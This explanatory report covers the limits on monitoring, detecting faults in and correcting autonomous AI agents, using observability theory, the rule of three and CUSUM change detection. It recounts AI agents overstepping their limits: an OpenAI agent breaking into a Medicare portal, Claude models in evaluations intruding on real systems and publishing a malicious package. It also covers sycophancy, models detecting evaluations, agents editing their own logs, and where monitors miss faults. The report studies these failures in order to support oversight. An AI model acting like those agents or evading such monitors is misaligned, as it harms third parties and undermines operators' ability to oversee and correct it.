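# Practical limits on deploying and correcting autonomous AI systems under incomplete information and delay

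## What operators do not know about a running system

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting through tools, such as a web browser or a database, with little or no approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. Operators see only part of what their agents do, often learn of faults late, and find that corrections take time or do not fully work. These three conditions affect how many agents an operator can safely run and how much freedom to give them.

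The operator rarely watches an agent work. Instead, the operator has a record of prompts, tool calls, outputs, error messages, and perhaps the agent's written reasoning, and tries to infer the agent's state from it. The state is the set of facts about the agent and its surroundings that determine what it will do next and what effect that will have. This inference can fail in at least five ways, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

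### Five gaps

Some events are never logged. On 19 February 2026, OpenAI, the company that develops ChatGPT, deployed a fix for a fault that had kept certain entries out of its audit logs, which customers can use to check who did what. It then tried to recover the missing entries, but the team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had no detailed history of changes to the database, and OpenAI's own copies of those changes were incomplete. OpenAI filled in what it could from other data and described the result as a partial recovery. This was an ordinary software fault that no agent caused, but the same limit applies to agents. Operators can recover an unlogged event only if another system kept a trace of it.

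Operators have records of other events but have not read them. In June 2026 an OpenAI research agent broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from emails tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to 19 June and OpenAI's internal note of it to 12 August or shortly before. OpenAI had the relevant logs throughout. Its message to the agency also went unread at first. OpenAI emailed it in the early hours of 10 September to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox.

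A third difficulty arises when records exist and someone is willing to read them, but no single party holds them all. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Logging every model call and every exchange with other agents would cost too much to be practical. Even if the bank paid for it, its records would be incomplete, because several actors hold the data and do not share it.

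Agents' effects on third parties occur outside the operator's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces of OpenAI's agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. The agents had made nearly 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. A record of outgoing requests would show the operator the traffic but not what it did to the wiki. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, which wrote their database queries and one user's access key into a publicly visible log. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected and disclosed an attack by agents, and OpenAI established only by investigating afterwards that its own models were responsible.

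Finally, operators do not know the system's reasons for acting. The Medicare agent, which was assigned to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian body and then turned to another. A complete log would record that exact sequence, but not whether the agent understood the refusal as a prohibition or as a technical obstacle. This matters for correction because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but would do little about an agent that understood the prohibition and continued. After the Hugging Face attack, the evaluation organisation METR had to reconstruct the agents' motives from their transcripts.

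Reading a model's written reasoning helps operators understand what it is doing, but how much it helps is unsettled. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite research that found early promise in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before it answers. The researchers called for more work on how to build such monitors. The report also cites an exercise in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Few companies that deploy someone else's model have its training data.

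### Why more logging may not help

Control theory, the engineering of systems steered by feedback, formalizes part of this problem with the concept of observability, which Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over some finite period, together with the known inputs, determine its starting state. In the simplest case, the state is a list of n numbers x that changes at each step by a fixed rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors measure only y(t) = Cx(t). This system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. If the rank is lower, at least two different starting states produce identical outputs forever.

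For example, the state of a train on a straight track is its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to determine both, because two readings a second apart also give the speed. (The rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the rank is 2.) A speed sensor alone can never determine the position, because two trains ten kilometres apart and moving at the same speed produce the same log, however often the sensor takes readings. (Every row is (0, 1), so the rank stays at 1.) Adding one position reading would determine the state.

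Much agent logging has the same limitation as the speed sensor. When an agent deletes a directory, the operator can record the command, the time, the tokens that led up to it and the file system's reply, but these records don't show whether another copy of the files exists. The operator could find out with a single query to the backup server. In software, "observability" usually refers to the collection of logs, metrics and traces, so a company can buy a great deal of it and still have little observability in Kalman's sense.

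The analogy is limited because Kalman's test assumes known equations of motion. Nobody has those for a language model acting on the open internet, where the same instruction can produce different behaviour on two occasions. An operator therefore knows less than the theory assumes, since the rule that links state to output is also uncertain. The test is also stricter than an operator needs. Engineers often settle for detectability, a weaker condition under which the parts of the state that nobody can infer die out by themselves. An operator can likewise tolerate not knowing about things that fade harmlessly, but needs to measure those that persist or spread.

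The resources needed for monitoring also limit what operators can know. Srikumar and Nguyen note that network engineers coped with too much traffic by logging perhaps one packet in a thousand. Such sampling works well for faults that recur but badly for those that happen once. At that rate, a single bad action has a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded. If it recurs a thousand times, the chance of recording it at least once is about 63%, and it takes around three thousand repetitions to reach 95%. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher. They cite the example of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The computing overhead of its classifiers for policy violations fell from 23% to about 1% once a light check covered all traffic and the more expensive analysis ran only on what that check had flagged. However, any violation the light check misses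 never reaches the second analysis.

### What practitioners reported to NIST

The report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest collection of practitioners' views on these difficulties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These counts add up to 216, although the methods appendix gives a total of over 250 participants and the acknowledgements mention about 200 external experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers, none later than June 2025, by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring.

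| Category | Question it addresses | A difficulty that practitioners or the literature raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift; lack of reliable reference answers |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Logs fragmented over distributed machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
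| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Following models that anyone can download, once released |

The method produces a list of experts' concerns but does not measure how often each problem occurs. The organisers worked from notes because they did not record the sessions. Because of the cutoff, the material also predates the agent incidents of 2026, but the detailed findings match those incidents fairly well.

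A developer does not know how its model is being used unless the deployer monitors that use and reports back. The deployer may be unable to share this information because activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids it to share without consent, or because it has promised its business customers confidentiality. Staff also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Identifiers that would let a third party recognise an agent and trace its activity are not yet standard, and according to one of the works in the review, timestamps and details of activity might expose the user behind the agent.

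Drift is the gradual departure of a system, or of its inputs, from the conditions under which it was tested. Software can compare this month's inputs with those from the test period and raise an alarm when the two distributions differ. Checking whether the system's answers have become worse, however, requires correct answers to compare them with, and after deployment these are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. Participants also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. One asked what happens to the measurement of drift when monitoring and intervention form a tighter loop. This matters because each intervention changes the system whose drift the operator is trying to measure.

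When an agent's work runs across many machines, the logs are stored in different places and someone has to assemble them. In systems of many agents, according to one source in the review, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The operator's assembled record therefore combines states from slightly different times. This hardly matters for a slow process, but if agents react to each other within seconds, the record may show a combination of states that never existed.

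The report leaves open how often to monitor a running system, who should do it, who must act on the findings, and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Participants could not agree on what "continuous" monitoring should mean in practice, or on whether to re-evaluate on a schedule or after particular events. The literature had no rule for when re-evaluation may stop. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, repeats several of these in its highlighted questions.

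### What a clean test leaves open

Extensive testing before deployment cannot fully make up for poor visibility afterward, because a series of tests without failures does not rule out rare ones. Suppose each run of a system fails independently with the same unknown probability p, and n test runs produce no failures. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p for which this probability is still at least 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

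After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At a million runs a day, that result is compatible with as many as about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot establish whether it is. Lowering the bound to one failure a day at that volume would take about three million clean runs.

Both assumptions behind the figure tend to make the system look more reliable than it is. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and each task either always succeeds or always fails, the test contains only 100 independent observations and the bound rises to about 3%. The rule also applies only if the tester would have noticed any failure. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

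The best-known application of the argument is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on the market.

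Commercial service has since supplied the miles that test fleets could not. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counted 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, and its fleet has kept driving. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would leave an upper bound of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than double the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. If a tally counts such crashes regardless of blame, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 for one event and 6.3 for two, and the required mileage rises in proportion. Passing 275 million miles therefore does not by itself show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The evidence on injuries is already good because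 they are much more common. Over 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, found significantly fewer injury crashes than among human drivers in the same cities. This safety evidence exists because the cars were already carrying passengers.

This arithmetic depends on the test runs coming from the same population as the runs in deployment, and often they do not. Users make requests that no tester thought of, and their habits change as they get used to a system. An agent's environment also changes as websites are rebuilt and other agents arrive. Rao and colleagues add that some models have been able to detect when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass any number of tests, and the 3/n bound then applies only to its behaviour in tests.

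The agent that entered the Medicare portal came from OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. It lacked the safeguards of the public models, so evidence about those models would not have shown what it might do. Although the agent was nominally in a test, it reached real websites.

### When the agent knows more than the human

The operator's ignorance is a measurement problem, but it may also affect what a well-designed agent should do. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot is uncertain how good the action would be, but the human knows. A rational human stops only harmful actions, so the robot never loses by waiting and usually gains. Its uncertainty about what the human wants therefore gives it a reason to defer.

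Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their version, each side may have private information, but both want the same outcome. They proved that in optimal play the agent sometimes acts without letting the human decide, even though the human is perfectly rational.

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth +3, unless they have no backup and a customer still needs them, in which case it is worth −5. Leaving them alone is worth 0. Only the agent can see whether a backup exists, and only the human knows whether the customer needs the files. There is a 50% chance that a backup exists and a 50% chance that the customer needs the files. The agent can ask the human whether to delete them, but it cannot tell the human whether there is a backup.

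If the agent always asks, the human agrees whenever nobody needs the files. When someone does need them, deletion has an even chance of scoring +3 or −5, an average of −1, so the human refuses. The average result is 1.5. If the agent never asks, the average is 1.0. The best policy is to delete without asking when the agent sees a backup and to ask when it sees none. A human who knows this policy can infer from being asked that no backup exists, and decide correctly. The average is then 2.25, the same as if both had full information. This is higher than when the agent always asks because the human no longer blocks harmless deletions.

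One remedy is to let the agent mention the backup. With full and truthful communication, it could always ask the operator and lose nothing. Garber and colleagues showed that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but that a limited channel can make the optimal agent defer less often than it would with no channel. An operator therefore cannot assume that adding a short status message will increase deference.

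The theorem shows that an agent can share its operator's goals and still not defer to the operator. It rests on strong assumptions, namely that the agent and human share one payoff, reason perfectly, know the probabilities and each other's policy, and play the game only once. We can't be certain that present language-model agents meet any of these conditions. The theorem does not show that they compute such policies, and it does not explain the intrusions of 2026. Nor does it justify an agent bypassing its operator, since an agent that is wrong about the backup will follow the same policy and destroy the files. The operator also can't tell from the logged command whether the agent was right to skip the question, because the command is the same either way.

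### The price of finding out afterwards

Operators can try to reconstruct later what they could not know at the time. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity, which followed the Hugging Face attack, is the clearest public indication of how much work this takes. In October 2026, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* (Zahn) reported that the company was working back through its records month by month. The records total about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*). OpenAI estimates that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text.

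A broad search picks out candidates, three passes of AI review narrow them down, and human investigators examine what remains. The search uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced processors and costs over half a million dollars a day, or some $15 million a month. That is roughly three dollars per processor per hour, a plausible price for computing alone, so the investigators' salaries may be extra. The daily figure comes from OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) and the other press accounts repeat it, and no outsider has published a check of it.

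By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notified an organisation if a model had bypassed security controls without authorisation or had affected the availability of a service, and it preferred to notify in doubtful cases. A notice therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent reached private data. The cases ranged from the use of exposed credentials to what OpenAI calls agent spam, in which agents post on other people's websites. Zahn reported that one month into the review the company had found no second compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but that it expected further cases, some of them months old.

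Together with the rule of three, these results show why testing would have had little chance of finding the problem. Information Age reports that the review that found the Medicare case covered billions of agent runs. If there were one faulty run for each of the hundred or so notified organisations, and a billion runs in total, the rate would be one in ten million, and a test of 3,000 runs would have had about a 0.03% chance of including a faulty one. The real number of faulty runs is surely higher, since many agents could visit one site and the review had not finished. But even at a hundred times that rate, such a test would include no faulty runs about 97 times in 100.

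The reconstruction also depended on other people's records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had used the public reporting interface to run commands on the server, had read parts of program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency's security staff then began to confirm the vulnerability themselves, because OpenAI's logs recorded what the agent had sent and received, but only the agency could inspect the server.

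## How long faults go unnoticed

Nearly three months passed between the night OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal and the day Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. Such a delay has four parts. The fault must first produce a noticeable effect, and a bug can go months before anything triggers it. Somebody must then recognise the effect as a fault rather than ordinary variation. The operator must trace it to a source, such as a particular update or run, and tell the people affected. The detection delay covers only the first two parts, ending when the operator recognises the fault.

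The people affected by a fault are sometimes the first to notice it. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and users sometimes notice that a model has got worse weeks before its developer does.

### The shortest possible wait

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's runs normally fail, and 0.2% fail after an update. A single failure doesn't prove that the rate has risen, because failures also happened before the update. An operator who raises the alarm at every small cluster of failures will catch the change early but will also have many false alarms. Waiting for overwhelming evidence avoids most false alarms but leaves the fault running longer. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this trade-off.

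The statistician E. S. Page proposed its standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. The monitor keeps a running score of the evidence that a change has happened. After each run it takes the probability of the observed result if the system is faulty, divides it by the probability of that result if the system is normal, and adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to the score. Whenever the score would fall below zero, the monitor sets it back to zero. When the score reaches a threshold h, the monitor raises the alarm. In symbols, the score after run n is

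S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)])

where xₙ is the result of the run, and f₁ and f₀ give its probability under faulty and normal behaviour.

In the example, a failed run is twice as likely under faulty behaviour, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A successful run is slightly less likely (99.8% against 99.9%), so it subtracts about 0.001. Roughly 690 successes therefore offset one failure. Before the update, a failure occurs about once in 1,000 runs, so the score keeps falling back to zero. After the update, a failure occurs about once in 500 runs, and the score rises. The method works in general because of this switch from downward to upward drift, according to the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). Without the reset to zero, a long healthy period would build up a large negative score, which a later fault would have to offset before it could trigger the alarm.

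In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden established how fast any such method can be. His result depends on two quantities. One is the average run length to false alarm, γ, which is the average number of runs before the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. An operator who accepts one false alarm per million runs sets γ at 1,000,000. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between faulty and normal behaviour, D. It is the average of the logarithm above when the system is faulty, or in other words the average evidence that one faulty-period run supplies. For runs that either succeed or fail, with a failure rate of p₀ normally and p₁ after the change,

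D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)].

If the faulty system produces the same results as the normal one, D is zero. It grows as the two diverge.

Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, meaning the average number of runs from the change to the alarm when both the moment of the change and the results before it are as unfavourable as possible. He showed that Page's CUSUM comes close to the minimum when γ is large, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, recounts. That minimum is roughly

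ln γ / D.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a threshold of ln γ is high enough to keep false alarms within the allowance. Each run supplies D units of evidence on average, so the wait is ln γ divided by D. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model produces in sequence. The signal was strong, at about 3.5 units of evidence per token, and with one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of only 1.3 tokens.

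A failure rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% gives a far weaker signal. D is then about 0.000387, and the logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the formula gives roughly 36,000 runs. If the rate instead rises from 0.1% to 1%, D is about 0.0141 and the formula gives roughly 980 runs. A busier system completes these runs in less time.

| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Runs before the alarm | Wait at 1,000 runs a day | Wait at 1,000,000 runs a day |
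|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 36,000 | 36 days | 51 minutes |
| 1% | about 980 | about a day | 85 seconds |

The larger operator finds out a thousand times sooner, but by then its system has completed as many runs as the smaller operator's, so the fault has done as much harm. In the first case, each operator has about 71 failures between the update and the discovery, twice the normal number.

Larger scale may even increase the harm. One false alarm per million runs means one in almost three years for the small operator and one a day for the large one. If the large operator also wants a false alarm only every thousand days, it must set γ at a billion, and the formula then gives a detection delay of about 54,000 runs. Delays that people cause do not shrink with scale either. If nobody reads an alarm for eight hours, the small operator completes about 330 runs in that time and the large one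 about 330,000.

Lorden's formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and it overstates the wait when each run provides this little evidence. For the doubled rate, a threshold of ln γ would produce about one false alarm in four billion runs, far fewer than the operator allowed. If the threshold were lowered until false alarms came once in a million runs, CUSUM would need roughly 12,000 runs on average to detect the doubling and somewhat under 600 to detect the rise to 1%. The comparison between the two operators still holds because these delays are also measured in runs.

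The calculation also assumes that the operator knows both failure rates in advance, that runs fail independently, that the change is sudden and lasting, and that the monitor checks every run. An operator who checks one run in a hundred still needs to check 36,000 runs, by which time the system has completed 3.6 million.

The most important assumption is that the monitor recognises every fault it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the formula's delay for the doubled rate rises to about 71,000 runs. False positives lengthen the delay more. If the monitor recognises every fault but also flags 1% of good runs as faulty, false alarms outnumber true failures, so each run provides only about a ninth as much evidence and the delay becomes several times longer.

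This assumption is doubtful for agents. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour: slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination that is visible only across a group of agents, agents' edits to their own logs, and the use of permitted tools for unintended purposes. CUSUM could help with slow attempts because it adds up small pieces of evidence, but its score won't rise if the check passes each attempt as normal.

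### Two faults that the tests missed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the fault got through the company's checks. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good evaluation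 and A/B test results, despite the testers' reservations.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

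Recognizing the fault therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout. This is quick, but it doesn't account for the remarks testers made before the launch. Those remarks were weak evidence of a real problem, while the stronger signal from users wrongly favored the update. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, a monitor that relied on their approval could have counted part of the fault as an improvement, and more data of the same kind would only have reinforced that error.

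The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models later that year took longer to recognise. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the system overlook the most probable next token. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the number of requests affected by the first fault. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

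Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, because user complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a run affected by a fault could still end in a correct answer.

The theory helps explain why a fault affecting 0.8% of requests was so hard to detect. When a fault shifts a noisy measure only slightly, D grows roughly with the square of the shift. So if the same damage reaches 16% of requests, twenty times the share, each request provides up to about 400 times as much evidence in an overall quality score. Averaging over all requests also hid how unevenly the fault affected users, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's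 programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Tracking quality user by user might have given a clearer signal.

The sources were also hard to find. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults had occurred. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that had corrupted characters, and on 4 September it deployed a fix for the misrouting. It removed the code behind the third fault from one model the same day. On 12 September, after noticing further user reports that matched the third fault, it removed the code from another model.

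That third fault, which had also long been dormant, came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide the bug. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. For the roughly eight months it was in place, a monitor of Claude's answers would have had little to detect.

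On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

Both histories rest on the developers' own accounts, which give no complaint counts, so outsiders cannot estimate how early complaints could have revealed the faults. In response, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. A new test mainly helps catch faults similar to the one that prompted it, although continuous evaluation could catch others that lower the same scores.

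### Delays in agent incidents

An agent can do serious harm in a single run, so an operator has to recognise the first failure rather than wait for the failure rate to rise. How long that takes depends mostly on when someone examines the record of the run.

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). The company recognised the intrusion only in August, while reviewing past runs, and had documented it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. Identifying the source took little extra time because OpenAI had found the case in its own records. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, bringing the total delay to 84 days (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

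According to emails that Information Age examined, the security team at Services Australia, a government agency, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

For those 29 days, OpenAI had a record of a way into a government server, and the agency that ran the server did not know about it. Anyone else who found the same route could have used it. A reporting deadline that starts when the operator learns of an incident could have eliminated most of this delay, but it would not have shortened the first 55 days.

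OpenAI took four weeks to notify Services Australia, and its email also turned out to have an important detail wrong. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the intrusions and for the company's handling of them. Its list of what the model had retrieved from the agency, as reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), includes credentials.

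Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people early, even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). That lesson weakens the usual argument for waiting until an investigation is complete. Public disclosure may still take longer, because a framework that OpenAI published on 16 September puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware suggests that this is why the Medicare case was missing from the six reports released with the framework. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice for Slow Track cases as soon as possible.

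OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, the 55 days would shrink to the time it takes someone to respond to an alert. But the claim concerns a case that OpenAI already understands, and others are less clear. The same review found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health. According to the statement reproduced by IT-Online, it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system. A monitor cannot reliably classify such a run as a fault when the investigators are unsure.

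Anthropic's search of its own records was much faster once it began. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into simulated computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July 2026 and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

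The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three. Neither had detected the intrusion, so an operator relying on outside complaints would not have learned of it from them.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had routinely read a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 6% chance of reading any of the six. Anthropic says real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

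In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real computers. The removal limited the package's spread, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from the July review.

The Indian Express reports that Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their agents tried to reach websites in ways that exceeded their remit, but it gives no dates that would show how long the attempts went unnoticed.

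The broadest figure comes from 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The AI security company Manifold Security compiled them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first such action to disclosure was 70 days. The 70 days include the time companies spent investigating and deciding what to publish, so the figure is longer than the detection delay alone.

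Manifold has a commercial interest in concern about agents, and its sample contains only incidents that became public. The sample therefore omits incidents that nobody has found, those that companies have kept private, and those from mid-2026 that will take many more months to surface. These omissions probably make the median delay shorter than it would be for all incidents. Several cases may also have come out of the same retrospective review, in which case the 59 delays are not independent.

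By Manifold's count, disclosures fully explained the root cause of only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version for only 12%. Another company running the same model could not tell from most of these disclosures whether its own agents had the same fault.

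## Why corrections are slow or incomplete

After an operator recognises a fault, correcting it can take four steps: stopping the system, restoring its records and settings to a sound state, repairing its effects on the outside world, and preventing the fault from happening again. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Friction, meaning anything that makes a correction slower, costlier or less complete than the operator intended, can arise at every step.

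Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. One Monday morning, a network fault cuts off the bank's confirmations, so the agent assumes its payments failed and tries again. By noon it has ordered second payments for 100 invoices of $1,000 each.

The operator notices and revokes the agent's access to the bank account. This stops new orders, but ten of the duplicates are already in the bank's afternoon queue and still go out. The operator then reloads the agent's records from Sunday night's backup, which lists all 100 invoices as unpaid. If the operator restarts the agent now, it will pay them a third time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

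Recovering the money and preventing further duplicate payments are separate tasks. The company asks the 100 suppliers for refunds. Of these, 95 pay and five never reply, which leaves the company $5,000 short. Even if all 100 had paid, the next lost confirmation would cause the same duplicates. To prevent that, the bank must recognise a repeated order, or the agent must check the account statement before it tries again, but neither change would recover the missing $5,000.

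### Why stopping takes time

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. The program, which used no modern AI, split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure in detail. The order settled the US securities regulator's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

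In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a flag that activated this old function, which no longer counted the shares already traded. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customer requests that were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

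Knight was slow to stop the program mainly because authority to stop it was unclear, not because the error went undetected. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails naming the error before the market opened, although Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Engineers then searched for the cause while the program went on trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that its engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

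The engineers' attempt also shows that an earlier version is not always safe. An agent that carries out repairs can make the same kind of mistake. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by basing further actions on it.

Even a prompt and clear order to stop may not end everything an agent has set in motion. An agent can start sub-agents, schedule later jobs or leave programs on other people's machines, and ending the original run does not necessarily end these. The malicious package that Anthropic's model put on the PyPI registry would have stayed there even if Anthropic had shut the model down a second later. The software around an agent can also keep running after the agent stops. Wang and colleagues examined 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent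 directs several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the directing agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding script then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

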